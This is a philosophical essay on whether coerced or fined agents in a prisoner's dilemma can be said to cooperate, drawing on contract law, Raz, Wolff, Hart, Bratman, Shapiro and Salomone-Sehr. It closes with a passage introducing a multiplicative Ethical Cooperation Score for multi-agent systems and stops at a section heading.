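Contract law covers such cases under the doctrine of duress. The 1984 edition of *Anson's Law of Contract*, an English textbook that Gilbert quotes, says that duress may consist of actual or threatened violence or imprisonment. On this account, a court asks whether the threat contributed to the person's decision to enter the contract, even if they might have entered it anyway.

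Some earlier judges asked whether the compulsion destroyed the victim's consent altogether, a test the textbook calls fallacious. The judge Lord Scarman described the typical victim as someone who submits intentionally because she sees no other practical choice, which fits Gilbert's view that Betty decides to sign. The law may still release her, and Gilbert accepts that it can have good reasons to do so, such as fairness. Lawyers call a contract void if it never had any legal effect, and voidable if it stands until the victim has it set aside. So if duress makes a contract voidable, the parties did make a contract.

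Philosophers have also argued about whether courts should enforce coerced agreements if they are voluntary. The answer depends on what we use the idea of voluntariness for. We use it partly to justify letting people trade on whatever terms they choose, since each side normally prefers the trade to being left alone, but Betty would rather have been left alone. We also hold people responsible for what they do voluntarily, and Chwang observes that someone who took a job at gunpoint has an excuse that someone who took it for the salary lacks. A coerced agreement could therefore be voluntary enough to count as an agreement but not voluntary enough for a court to enforce.

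### Who can claim the remaining rounds

If Gilbert is right, the agent that promised ten rounds has some reason to cooperate in the last seven. That doesn't mean the coordinator was entitled to threaten it, or that it may now demand the agent's cooperation. But her account also has the awkward implication that the agent can't properly end the agreement unless the coordinator releases it, even after the coordinator has lost the power to fine. The agent can still break the agreement, and may have an excellent reason to.

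The situation changes if the coordinator forced the agent to make its promise to the other player, who knows nothing about the threat. In a similar case of Chwang's, Arnold coerces Bill into promising to help Charlie move house. Chwang thinks that Bill's promise has no moral force, but that Bill has a moral reason to help because Charlie is innocently relying on him. If the agent defects, the other player loses a point by having trusted it and cooperated. The agent therefore has a reason to cooperate, or at least to warn the other player. Chwang's reason disappears once the other player learns of the threat and can stop relying on the promise, but Gilbert's remains until the other player releases the agent or one of them breaks the agreement.

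## Pressure can be justified

Even if the agent still owes the coordinator seven rounds, the coordinator may have had no right to threaten it. On a third view, whether the coordinator had that right depends on what justifies the threat. A driver who slows down only to avoid a fine is acting under pressure, but most people think the state is entitled to apply that pressure.

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Robert Paul Wolff (1970) distinguishes power, the ability to compel, from authority, the right to command and to be obeyed. A thief who takes Wolff's wallet at gunpoint has power over him, while a government that sends him a tax bill claims authority. He remarks that he may cheat the government, but nobody would speak of "cheating" a thief.

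The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three things philosophers mean by political authority. A state may be justified in issuing and enforcing orders. It may be able to give people a duty by ordering them to do something. Or it may have a right to rule, which includes both of these and a claim to its subjects' obedience. So the coordinator might be justified in collecting a fine even though the agent has no duty to obey the coordinator.

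### Service to the person who obeys

Wolff thinks authority conflicts with autonomy. He argues that because people can reason about what to do, they are obliged to work out for themselves what is right. An autonomous person may do what someone tells him, but not because he was told. If the captain of a sinking ship gives orders about the lifeboats, an autonomous passenger may follow them because disobedience would cause confusion. He would do the same for another passenger whom everyone else was obeying, so he isn't acknowledging the captain's authority. A state wants people to accept a duty to obey its laws simply because they are the laws, and Wolff thinks an autonomous person must reject that duty.

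The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended authority against this argument, although he valued autonomy and elsewhere set out conditions for it. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other would probably comply better with the reasons she already has if she treated the first person's directives as binding than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.

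Two further claims complete what Raz calls the service conception of authority. An authority should base its directives on reasons its subjects already have. The directives then replace those reasons in the subjects' deliberation, so subjects shouldn't weigh a directive against the reasons it was meant to reflect.

Taxes are a good example. People already have reasons to contribute a fair share to the common good, but they would find it hard to work out separately how much each should pay. If a tax authority can work this out better than they can, they follow their own reasons better by paying what it asks. The tax bill already reflects those reasons, so someone who considered them again alongside it would be counting them twice.

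Authority of this kind covers only people who would do better by following its directives, and only the matters on which they would. Raz therefore doubts that states have all the authority they claim. He also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose someone's friends better than he would, but he should still choose them himself.

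The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to use this account against Wolff. One is to say that a person can autonomously decide to stop deciding for herself in some area, because she sees that she will do better that way. The other is to deny that she has any duty of autonomy, as long as following the authority reliably leads her to act on good reasons.

Wolff could reply that she has still given up her autonomy in that area, as he thinks a patient does when he puts himself in his doctor's hands. But he accepts that this can be reasonable, and even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. This seems to undermine his argument, because if it can be reasonable to give up some autonomy to a doctor, the loss of autonomy can't be enough to make an authority illegitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* reports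 that even A. John Simmons, who shares Wolff's doubts about the duty to obey the law, calls Wolff's argument a "failed attempt".

Raz's account has a different weakness, which Stephen Darwall illustrates with a financial adviser. Her client would make more money by following her instructions than by using his own judgement. But he doesn't have to answer to her if he ignores them, and she has no standing to demand that he obey. Raz replies that someone can have a duty to follow an authority's directives without the authority having a right to his obedience. He could also say that people are free not to pursue money, or that it matters more for the client to run his own life.

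These replies don't obviously help with a case from Thomas Christiano. George, who opposes the Nazis, accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he knows he will be worse at it than anyone else they could hire. He slows weapons production most by following their directions, so under the normal justification thesis they seem to have authority over him. N. P. Adams suggests that an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. Some such condition seems necessary, but then benefiting the person who obeys is not enough to give anyone the right to command.

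### A fair share of the burden

People can also owe obedience to each other. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. John Rawls adopted the principle and called the resulting duty the duty of fair play.

Suppose villagers keep their reservoir from running dry by watering their gardens only every other day. One neighbour waters hers every night. She uses too little water to affect the reservoir, and she would gain nothing by stopping, so it is hard to justify fining her for her own good. But she has water only because the others hold back, and they can reasonably complain that she doesn't do the same.

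Robert Nozick thought the principle would let people impose obligations on others just by giving them things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes his example, in which neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 people a day to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. You have sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to take part, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick is sure you don't have to give up your day.

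A common reply is that you received the benefit without accepting it. For Simmons, people can accept even a benefit that reaches everyone, but only if they think it is worth what they must contribute and know that it comes from a cooperative scheme. The occasional listener hasn't accepted the benefit in this sense. A neighbour who asked for a loudspeaker outside her own window would have.

This distinction answers Nozick, but it also limits what fair play can justify. The state's most important benefits include defence, law and order, and public health. As *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* points out, people can't "accept" such goods in the usual sense, since they receive them whatever they do. Simmons adds that most citizens think they buy these benefits from the government with their taxes, so few meet his second condition.

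George Klosko therefore drops the requirement that people accept the goods. He thinks that people owe their share if the goods are worth the effort of providing them, if the benefits and burdens are fairly distributed, and if anyone can be presumed to want the goods because a satisfactory life is impossible without them. Defence meets the last condition, unlike amusing stories. Simmons objects that Klosko is really relying on a duty to help supply essential goods, which has little to do with fairness. Simmons seems partly right, since the obligation now rests mainly on the importance of the goods, but fairness may still determine how much each person owes.

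Fair play also depends on why others obey, since they may follow the rules only because they fear the penalties. One critic of the theory argues that if mere compliance produces the same benefits as obeying the law because it is the law, we have no reason to think the benefits come from cooperation, and so no reason to think anyone owes a debt of fairness. A defender could reply that people who obey out of fear still carry the burden. But they haven't held back for each other's sake, so their complaint against a free rider is weaker. A fine is therefore easier to justify by fair play when most people would do their share without it.

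### Agreement in advance

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin defends pressure that people agree to put on themselves. He discusses resources that everyone can use freely, such as an open pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal, while all of them share the cost of overgrazing, so they ruin the pasture. His remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". People don't have to enjoy the coercion to agree to it. They grumble about taxes but accept that they must be compulsory, because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. Hardin also says that a bank robber acts as if the bank were a commons, and that we don't try to stop him only by appealing to his sense of responsibility.

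In a later article, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin limited his prediction of ruin to an "unmanaged commons". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had studied many managed ones. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes communities that kept pastures, forests and irrigation systems going for generations under rules the users made and enforced. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who did and kept half of each fine. Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, most users could help change the rules, and the monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated or serious offences.

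Ostrom was explaining why these arrangements last, and an arrangement can last without being legitimate. But her cases show that mutual coercion doesn't need a distant government, and that people who want to use a resource can have good reasons to accept penalties for misusing it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how self-interested players could agree on such a rule. Each player would most like a fine that applied only to the other, and neither would vote for one that applied only to itself. But both gain if the fine applies to both, so both can vote for it.

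Consent to a rule seems to carry over to its enforcement. Even Wolff accepts this in a later chapter of *In Defense of Anarchism*, where he imagines a community that votes unanimously to settle economic disputes by compulsory arbitration. A member who voted for this loses a case and would much rather not obey the ruling. Wolff thinks the member still has a duty to obey, and keeps his autonomy because the principles behind the ruling are his own. This is Wolff's one exception to the conflict between autonomy and authority. If consent had to be renewed each time, members could withdraw it whenever they were about to lose, and the arrangement would be useless.

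But the consent covers only what people agreed to. An agent that voted for a fine of 3 hasn't accepted a fine of 30, or a fine for a defection it didn't commit. John Locke also thought that no agreement could entitle a ruler to enslave his subjects or deliberately impoverish them.

### Those who voted against

Hardin requires only a majority to agree, which leaves open what the minority owes. Members might have promised at the start to accept whatever the majority decided. Wolff agrees that such a promise would create an obligation, but he thinks they would give up their autonomy by making it, since they would have to obey laws they had rejected. He calls this "voluntary slavery". He adds that people could equally have promised to obey a monarch, or a dictator chosen daily by lot, so the promise doesn't show that majority rule is special.

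Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to show that outvoted citizens remain free. He thought all citizens want the general good, and when they vote on a law, they give their opinion on whether it serves that good. On this view, someone who loses the vote learns he was mistaken, and if he had won, he would have got something he didn't want. Wolff compares the outvoted citizen to a traveller who asks for the Boston train, mishears the answer and runs towards the train for Philadelphia. A conductor who pushes him onto the Boston train makes him do what he wants.

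Wolff finds the argument invalid but not sinister. The argument can work only if the voters all want the same thing and the majority is a good guide to how to get it. An agent that votes against the fine because it has been getting 5 points a round from trusting partners isn't mistaken about anything. It wants a different outcome from the one the majority has imposed.

Outvoted members may be agreeing to the rule by staying in the group if they could easily join another. This argument is less convincing when leaving would be very hard, and David Hume compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship consents to the captain's commands by not jumping into the sea.

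David Estlund suggests that a refusal to consent can be void, just as consent to slavery is void. On his view, an agent that ought to have consented to a rule is still bound by it after refusing. But the duty then seems to come directly from whatever made the refusal wrong, such as the harm or unfairness of exploiting the others, and the imagined consent adds little. It is hard to see how agreement alone could bind someone who never agreed to the rule or to the vote.

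### The coordinator's fine and the voted rule

How the three justifications apply to the running example depends on the details, so the table takes four cases.

| Case | Service to the agent | Fair play | Prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator fines two self-interested players in a single round | No | No | No |
| Coordinator fines a short-sighted agent whose neighbour reciprocates | Perhaps | Weak | No |
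| Agents vote for a fine, and the agent voted in favour | If the rule helps it | Yes, if the others do their share | Yes |
| Agents vote for a fine, and the agent voted against | If the rule helps it | If it accepts the benefits | Only if it agreed to be bound by the vote |

In the single round, an order to cooperate doesn't help a self-interested player act on the reasons it already has, because defecting benefits it more. The fine changes which choice benefits the player more, but it does so by adding a new reason, and Raz's thesis concerns the reasons people have apart from the authority's directives. The order would help if the players already had a reason to care about each other's scores. Neither player has yet benefited from the other's restraint, so neither owes the other a fair share.

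The only defence of this fine is that both players end up with 3 points instead of 1. Simmons tests this kind of defence with a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and then governs it well. He thinks governing well doesn't give the state the right to rule there. Defenders of the state often reply that some ends, such as escaping violent disorder, are urgent enough to justify coercion without consent. Gaining an extra 2 points a round isn't that urgent. Preventing the collapse of the whole group might be, but the coordinator invented that danger.

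Raz's thesis applies more plausibly to the short-sighted agent. Against the neighbour who copies its last move, this agent would score 14 over ten rounds by always defecting, and 30 by cooperating every time as the coordinator directed. Here the coordinator helps the agent act on a reason it already had. But the coordinator could have done this by showing the agent the evidence about its neighbour. If such honest advice would persuade the agent, threatening it with a fine would need some further justification, such as the agent being too weak-willed to act on the advice.

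The three justifications disagree most about the agent that voted against the rule. Suppose it used to exploit its partners for 5 points a round and now gets 3. If it cares only about its own score, the rule doesn't benefit it, and it never agreed to the rule. Fair play gives the others the best claim against it, because its 5 points came from their cooperation. But the agent may say that it only received their cooperation and never accepted it. This objection sounds weak if the agent sought out cooperative partners, and stronger if the coordinator assigned them.

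They also disagree about bad rules. Agents might vote unanimously for a rule that takes more resources to police than it gains them. On Raz's thesis, the rule has no authority over agents who would do better by ignoring it. Fair play doesn't support it either, since the burden outweighs the benefits. But the agents agreed to it, so a consent theorist may say they must obey it until they repeal it.

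Conversely, the coordinator might design a better rule than the agents would choose for themselves. Raz's thesis then seems to favour the coordinator, because on his account a vote matters only if it leads people to act better on their reasons. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* concludes that the thesis doesn't capture what makes democratic authority legitimate. Raz makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, so he can reply that making the rule themselves may matter more to the agents than having the best one. But the more such matters there are, the less his view differs from one that requires consent.

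## Coercion and exploitation rule out cooperation

On the fourth view, people don't cooperate if one of them gets the others to take part by coercing or exploiting them. An agent that acts only to avoid a coordinator's fine is therefore not cooperating, even if the coordinator has every right to collect the fine and the agent promised to cooperate. This contradicts the behavioural definition, which counts this agent as cooperating because its move benefits its partner. The fourth view comes mostly from philosophers of action, who want to know how doing something together differs from doing it side by side.

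### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman described shared cooperative activity in a 1992 paper of that name. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Two people singing a duet show all three if each listens and adjusts to the other, intends that they sing it, and is ready to help if the other loses her place.

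Bratman's "mafia" case shows that two people can share a goal without cooperating. A man intends that he and a rival go to New York together, and plans to get them there by putting the rival in the boot of his car. The rival may have the same goal and plan to do the same to him. Whoever wins the struggle gets what he intended, since both men end up in New York. But the man in the boot does nothing to get them there. The driver doesn't respond to his plans and wouldn't help him carry them out.

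In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman later set out conditions that exclude this case. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston.

1. Each intends that they travel there together. ("Together" is neutral here, and would fit two strangers on the same plane.)
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another.
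4. Each will keep the intention as long as the other does, and only that long, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely out in the open.

The man with the car fails the second condition, because his plan would work whatever his passenger intended. The conditions also explain why the travellers support each other. If one of them can't manage her luggage, the other has a reason to help, because he intends for her to take part.

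Some kinds of deception fail the third condition. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, imagines two people cooking dinner who disagree about whether to add water or wine to a pan. While the one who wants water isn't looking, the other replaces her water with wine, and she pours it in. She has helped to cook the dinner, but not in the way she planned.

The fourth condition answers a worry that even ordinary joint activity restricts people's autonomy. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, points out that it isn't obvious how someone can intend a shared activity without settling what the others will do, and settling that for them would compromise their agency. Bratman answers that each traveller can predict that the other will go if she does, so she can count on the trip happening while the other still makes up his own mind.

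Unlike someone locked in a car boot, a person who is threatened can still act on their own intentions. In another of Bratman's cases, Japanese troops force British prisoners of war to help build a bridge over the River Kwai. The prisoners may make plans, adjust them to the troops' plans, and intend that the bridge gets built. Bratman allows people to share an intention for different reasons, and fear could be one of them, so the prisoners might meet all five conditions.

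Bratman accepts this result. In a remark from his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, quoted in the lecture notes *Joint Action*, he says that an activity involving coercion "seems ill-described as a cooperative activity" but may still be a shared intentional one. He admits that his terminology involves "a bit of linguistic legislation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if someone joins an activity mainly to control another participant, it may not even count as shared.

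### Cooperation without shared intentions

For Bratman, cooperation seems to be shared intentional activity without coercion. Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, agrees that coercion rules out cooperation but argues that shared intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

He asks us to imagine a large firm with many layers of management. A worker on the assembly line does her job well and follows her boss's instructions, but she doesn't care about the firm's profits and doesn't know what her work contributes to the final product. She seems to be cooperating with her colleagues and her boss, although she hasn't committed to any shared goal or plan.

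One objection is that the firm itself has the intention. According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group can have an intention that none of its members has. For example, a hiring committee that votes on each criterion separately may end up favouring a candidate no member would have chosen. Salomone-Sehr therefore changes the example to an old-fashioned firm whose director makes every decision alone. The intentions behind the work are then the director's, not the group's, but the employees can still cooperate. They also don't need the joint commitment Gilbert describes, since they may not have created their roles and may not be acting for a shared goal.

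Shapiro describes a similar case. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He then tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on a new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says he doesn't mind, because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have tried to change Charlie's mind, told Abel or picked up a brush. He evidently intended only to do what Abel told him. But if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two men still seem to have painted the house together.

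Salomone-Sehr thinks the same can happen without an employer. In one example, Claude is climbing at a gym when his friend Dominique, who wants to practise teaching, starts telling him which holds to grab. He would prefer to be left alone but follows her instructions to avoid upsetting her. She names some holds she thinks he can't reach, because she wants him to notice others nearby for his next attempt. Claude wants a hard workout, so he stretches and reaches them. They don't even share an intention about which holds he should use. Salomone-Sehr says they are still cooperating, because their actions fit together as part of her plan to teach him.

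Claude's case is less convincing than the firm's, since one could say he is only humouring her. But it would be strange to say that assembly-line workers begin to cooperate only when they start to care about profits.

### Shared intentions without cooperation

John Searle would say that the prisoners on the River Kwai cooperate in one respect. As Salomone-Sehr reads him, whether an activity is cooperative depends on how we describe it, and it is cooperative under the description the participants have in mind when they share the intention. Two chess players cooperate in "playing by the rules of chess" but not in "humiliating the loser". Similarly, the prisoners and the troops might cooperate in "building the bridge".

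To answer this, Salomone-Sehr needs a case in which the shared intention includes the uncooperative part. He imagines Azealia and Bryn, who play for the same football team. They can score if they share the work and the applause equally, or if one lets the other do more and take most of the credit, but not if both try to outshine each other. Azealia holds back, and Bryn takes advantage of this to outshine her. Azealia knows how competitive Bryn is and keeps her own part in mind, so both players intend to score by way of Bryn outshining Azealia. Salomone-Sehr says that, described this way, they aren't cooperating, because we usually contrast cooperating with taking advantage of someone who cooperates.

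Searle could reply that the players also share a simpler intention, to score a goal, and that they cooperate in scoring it. Salomone-Sehr thinks the disagreement would then be little more than verbal. He adds that if Bryn had threatened Azealia before the match to make her hold back, it would sound wrong to call their goal cooperative under any description.

The threat seems to be the better reason to deny that the two cooperated. Without it, Bryn would just be a selfish teammate, and most people watching would say that the two had cooperated to score.

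### What undermines someone's agency

Salomone-Sehr holds that people cooperate if and only if they coordinate their activities without any of them undermining another's agency. He says this definition captures an everyday notion of cooperation.

People coordinate, in his sense, when their activities depend on each other and serve a common purpose. Two boxers in a clinch adjust to each other's moves, but each is trying to frustrate the other, so they have no common purpose. Two people who happen to pick up litter on the same beach have the same purpose, but they aren't coordinating if neither's work depends on the other's. The participants don't need to have the purpose in mind. A driver may keep to the speed limit only to avoid a ticket and still serve the limit's purpose, which is to prevent accidents. Workers on an assembly line can also serve their supervisor's purpose without caring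 about it.

According to Salomone-Sehr, the two main ways of undermining someone's agency are coercion, which bypasses it, and exploitation, which hijacks it and may involve deception. Merely attempting to undermine someone's agency also rules out cooperation. He compares this with the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between treating someone as an informant, with whom one has a common purpose, and treating her as an object from which to extract information. The bridge builders are not cooperating by this standard, because the troops treat the prisoners as a source of labour.

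But not all coercion undermines agency. Suppose two thieves have agreed to steal the diamonds from a jeweller's shop. One stops to grab some gold chains, and the other coerces him into sticking to the plan. Salomone-Sehr suggests that this may even enhance the first thief's agency, because it helps him resist a temptation that would make him lose a much bigger gain. A fine that the agents voted for could work in the same way. An agent that wants everyone to cooperate, but is tempted to defect when its turn comes, might welcome the fine, in which case the fine wouldn't prevent it from cooperating. This is harder to argue for an agent that voted against the rule.

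The claim that coercion "bypasses" agency fits a man carried to New York in a car boot, who goes there whatever he decides, better than it fits someone who is threatened. A prisoner who works out of fear has decided to work, and as Gilbert argued about agreements, a person can decide something at gunpoint and mean it. If threats undermine agency, they must do so in some other way, perhaps by making the consequences of every alternative too severe.

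Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, distinguishes what he calls brute coercion from threats that change someone's incentives. In brute coercion, one person means to bypass another's intentions and plans, or doesn't care whether she does. His example is someone who "cooks dinner with" a friend by dragging him to a broken oven and handcuffing him to it, so that his body keeps the door closed. Blomberg thinks this is incompatible with cooperation even if the friend also wants them to cook dinner. He thinks a threat that changes someone's incentives is compatible with cooperation if it is made before or while the two form their intention.

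He compares this with how a person can control his own future conduct. Odysseus has himself tied to the mast so he can't steer towards the Sirens, and then struggles to get free. On Blomberg's view, the tying and the struggling don't form one intentional action, even if Odysseus intends throughout to sail past the island. But Odysseus could have asked the sorceress Circe to threaten to burn down his home if he gave in to the Sirens. He would then have resisted them by his own choice, and his earlier and later actions would have formed one intentional action.

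Blomberg argues that people who think of themselves as one agent can still coerce each other, so thinking this way isn't enough to explain cooperation. Some philosophers hope it is, because it would spare participants, especially young children, the complicated intentions about intentions that Bratman describes. In Blomberg's view, people who all act for the goal of an imagined single agent can use brute force on each other without being irrational or mistaken about anything. For example, a cook who regards herself and her friend as one agent whose goal is dinner might handcuff him to the oven if that is the best way to get dinner. Blomberg thinks the idea can succeed if the participants instead pursue the goal of a single body whose parts are working properly together.

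For John Rawls, cooperation requires more than the absence of force. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguishes it from activity that a central authority merely coordinates by giving orders. People who cooperate follow publicly recognised rules that they accept as a proper way to regulate their conduct. The terms must also be fair, so that each person can reasonably accept them if the others do too.

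The director who makes every decision alone may fail Rawls's test, although Salomone-Sehr counts the employees as cooperating if the director doesn't undermine their agency. Orders can still be part of cooperation in Rawls's sense. Shapiro describes friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia and choose one of the group as captain, because on their last trip they couldn't coordinate in storms or decide whether to stop in Maine. The captain gives orders under an arrangement that the crew accepts, whereas a coordinator that imposes a fine on its own acts without one.

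### Conscripts and badly paid workers

One could object that this view excludes too much, since conscripts fighting a war and badly paid workers building ships both seem to cooperate a great deal.

Shapiro wants to explain how such large enterprises are possible. He thinks accounts like Bratman's fail because they require everyone to be committed to the joint activity, but a large group nearly always includes people who are indifferent or hostile to it. In a firm the size of Microsoft, most employees have never heard of each other, so their intentions can't depend on one another's in the way Bratman requires.

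On Shapiro's account, a group acts together if someone has designed a plan for its members and most of them accept it. Accepting a plan means committing to do one's own part and to let the others do theirs. Members must also carry out their parts intentionally, settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and know that these conditions are met. They needn't want the plan to succeed. Planners can make up for members' lack of enthusiasm with detailed instructions, supervision and people in authority who settle disputes.

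A conscript who hates the war but follows orders can therefore act together with the rest of the army. Shapiro says that, strictly speaking, only the members who accept the plan are acting together, so a conscript who rejects it can't be. An army that handles disputes by shooting deserters might also fail the condition that conflicts be resolved peacefully.

Salomone-Sehr can agree that indifferent employees cooperate, since his own examples include them. He excludes only those whom another participant coerces or exploits. Because his condition concerns only how the participants treat each other, he also has a good reply about conscripts. Two conscripts who carry a stretcher together don't undermine each other's agency, so they can cooperate with each other even if neither cooperates with the officer who threatens them. Similarly, two agents that a coordinator fines for defecting may cooperate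 with each other but not with the coordinator. Shapiro quotes Marx's remark that the capital that employs wage-labourers brings about their cooperation. This also fits the reply, because the remark describes cooperation among the workers.

Badly paid workers are a harder case. Salomone-Sehr says that exploitative firms aren't cooperative even when both sides benefit, as when exploited workers are better off than the unemployed. He also accepts that an employer may have no real choice, because paying more than starvation wages would put her out of business. Workers in two factories could make the same movements, follow the same instructions and have the same attitudes to their jobs, while one factory pays fairly and the other exploits them. On his view, only the workers in the first factory cooperate with their employer, although an observer on the factory floor might see no difference. It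 is surprising that workers could find out from a set of accounts that they never cooperated, though the view isn't absurd, since people can find out in the same way that someone has exploited them.

Ordinary language doesn't clearly support him either. A bank robber may tell the staff that nobody will get hurt if they cooperate, and a newspaper may later report that they cooperated. Kirk Ludwig agrees with this usage. According to Fiebich's *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency*, Ludwig holds that minimal cooperation needs only a shared intention and is compatible with coercion.

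| Case | Bratman | Ludwig | Salomone-Sehr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners build a bridge under threat and share the intention to build it | Perhaps shared and intentional, but not cooperative | Cooperative | Not cooperative |
| An employee whom nobody coerces or exploits does her job but shares no intention with the others | Doesn't meet his conditions | Not cooperative | Cooperative |
| Commuters avoid bumping into each other in a crowded station | Doesn't meet his conditions | Not cooperative | Cooperative |

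(Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, so an activity that doesn't meet them might still count in some other way.)

Salomone-Sehr expects some readers to think he is too generous in counting the commuters as cooperating. He replies that they are doing something together, sharing a crowded space, and that station staff might thank them for their cooperation. But staff might also thank a passenger for cooperating with a ticket inspector to avoid a fine. If being thanked for cooperation is evidence of cooperation, it is also evidence against his claim that coercion rules cooperation out. The ticket inspector example is therefore a successful objection to the claim that cooperation in the everyday sense always excludes coercion, though people may also use the word in a narrower sense that does exclude it.

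### Degrees of undermining

On Salomone-Sehr's definition, cooperation is all-or-nothing, even though a person can undermine someone's agency to different degrees. Troops who threaten to shoot a prisoner and a teammate who takes more than her share of the applause both rule out cooperation, at least under some description of what they do.

Salomone-Sehr could say that undermining someone's agency has a threshold, just as being tall does, and that a slight imposition falls below it. This would be a reasonable answer if his definition didn't also rule out cooperation when someone only attempts to undermine another's agency. Suppose two friends would gladly cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but one of them is anxious and threatens to fine the other half a point for defecting. The fine is too small to sway even a purely selfish player, who would still score more by defecting, and the friend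 ignores it. If the threat was an attempt to undermine her agency, the definition implies that the two aren't cooperating even though the attempt had no effect, which seems too strict.

Ludwig uses a different kind of scale. In Fiebich's summary, full cooperation requires shared intention, absence of conflict, willingness to help and full effort, but people can still cooperate without the last three. For example, workers who deliberately slow down in protest still cooperate with management to some extent. Salomone-Sehr also accepts a fuller kind of cooperation that requires willingness to help. He denies that ordinary cooperation requires it, because contestants who sing a duet but receive separate marks can cooperate without wanting to help each other.

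None of these features measures coercion, though. A prisoner could share the intention, avoid conflict, help the others and work as hard as he can, all because the guards have frightened him. He would then have all four features of full cooperation. Ludwig's scale therefore leaves anyone who thinks that coercion damages cooperation still needing to explain how much damage a given amount of coercion does.

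### A moral verdict in the word

Two people could agree about everything that happens in the low-wage factory and still disagree about whether the workers cooperate with their employer, because only one of them thinks the wages are exploitative. A biologist or an economist who wanted to count cases of cooperation would first have to decide which cases are exploitative, which is a moral question.

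Salomone-Sehr accepts this. He says that coercion and exploitation are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate, and that disagreements about cooperation may therefore be partly moral. According to Blomberg, Bratman also calls the notion of cooperation that excludes coercion a moralised one. The objection applies less to Rawls, because he describes cooperation as part of an account of a just society and does not claim to report how people use the word.

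It is hard to see what would settle whether the everyday word has this moral content. *Joint Action* argues that examples and intuitions can't settle questions such as whether all joint actions are cooperative, which rival theories answer differently even though each is internally coherent. It also criticizes philosophers for defining cooperation by shared intentions and then using shared intentions to explain how people manage to cooperate. Salomone-Sehr avoids this circularity because he doesn't define cooperation by shared intentions. But he says he relies mostly on intuitions for his counterexamples, so the first criticism applies to him too.

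A defender of the fourth view could try to remove the moral content by excluding only brute coercion. We can tell whether the cook bypassed her friend's intentions when she handcuffed him to the oven by looking at what she did and what she cared about, without deciding whether she wronged him. But then the fourth view would no longer exclude threats. The agent that complies to avoid the coordinator's fine would count as cooperating, provided it met the other conditions, and so would the prisoners on the River Kwai. To exclude them, the defender has to explain which threats undermine agency and why, and do the same for exploitation. On most accounts, exploitation involves unfairness, so the moral content is likely to return.

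This objection holds against using the word this way in science, but less so elsewhere. Salomone-Sehr gives a good reason to want a word with this meaning. Managers may encourage employees to care about the firm's profits even when higher profits won't benefit the employees and may mean exhausting work. If the employees come to share the managers' goal, a philosopher who thinks shared intentions guarantee cooperation has to call the result cooperative. So does an observer who records only how well everyone works together, and neither description gives the employees a way to say what is wrong.

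## Autonomy as one factor in an ethical score

In their March 2026 paper, de Curtò and de Zarzà propose a way to measure how much pressure damages cooperation. They still count pressured behaviour as cooperation, but they score it lower the more the pressure reduces autonomy.

De Curtò and de Zarzà aim to prevent what they call "manipulative equilibria". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation where no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. They seem to use the word more loosely, for a population that has settled into a high rate of cooperation because someone keeps manipulating it. Such a population would seem to be doing well to anyone who looked only at its cooperation rate.

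Researchers often report the cooperation rate as their main result. In July, for example, de Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM narratives to parameterized cooperation policies in multi-agent systems*, used a language model to decide which agents should receive a message and how forceful it should be. Their main finding was that this raised cooperation from 76.0 to 82.6 per cent. They suggest that ethical limits, such as a ban on misleading claims, could be imposed on the messages before they are sent.

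### The Ethical Cooperation Score

The March paper instead ranks outcomes by an Ethical Cooperation Score, or ECS:

ECS = *C* × *A* × *I* × *F*

*C* is the share of agents that cooperate and *A* is autonomy retention. *I* is epistemic integrity, a score for how truthful the messages are, and *F* is fairness between the best-connected agents and the rest. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. If 90 per cent of agents cooperate, autonomy is 0.8, and integrity and fairness are both 1, the ECS is 0.72. The score is the same if 72 per cent cooperate and the other three factors are all 1.

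De Curtò and de Zarzà multiply the factors so that a high cooperation rate can't hide a failure elsewhere. If they took an average, a population in which everyone cooperated because of a complete lie could still score 0.75. In a product, a zero for any factor makes the score zero. Above zero, however, the factors can compensate for each other, so doubling the cooperation rate exactly makes up for halving autonomy. Salomone-Sehr's definition allows no such trade.

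### A simulation with numerical agents

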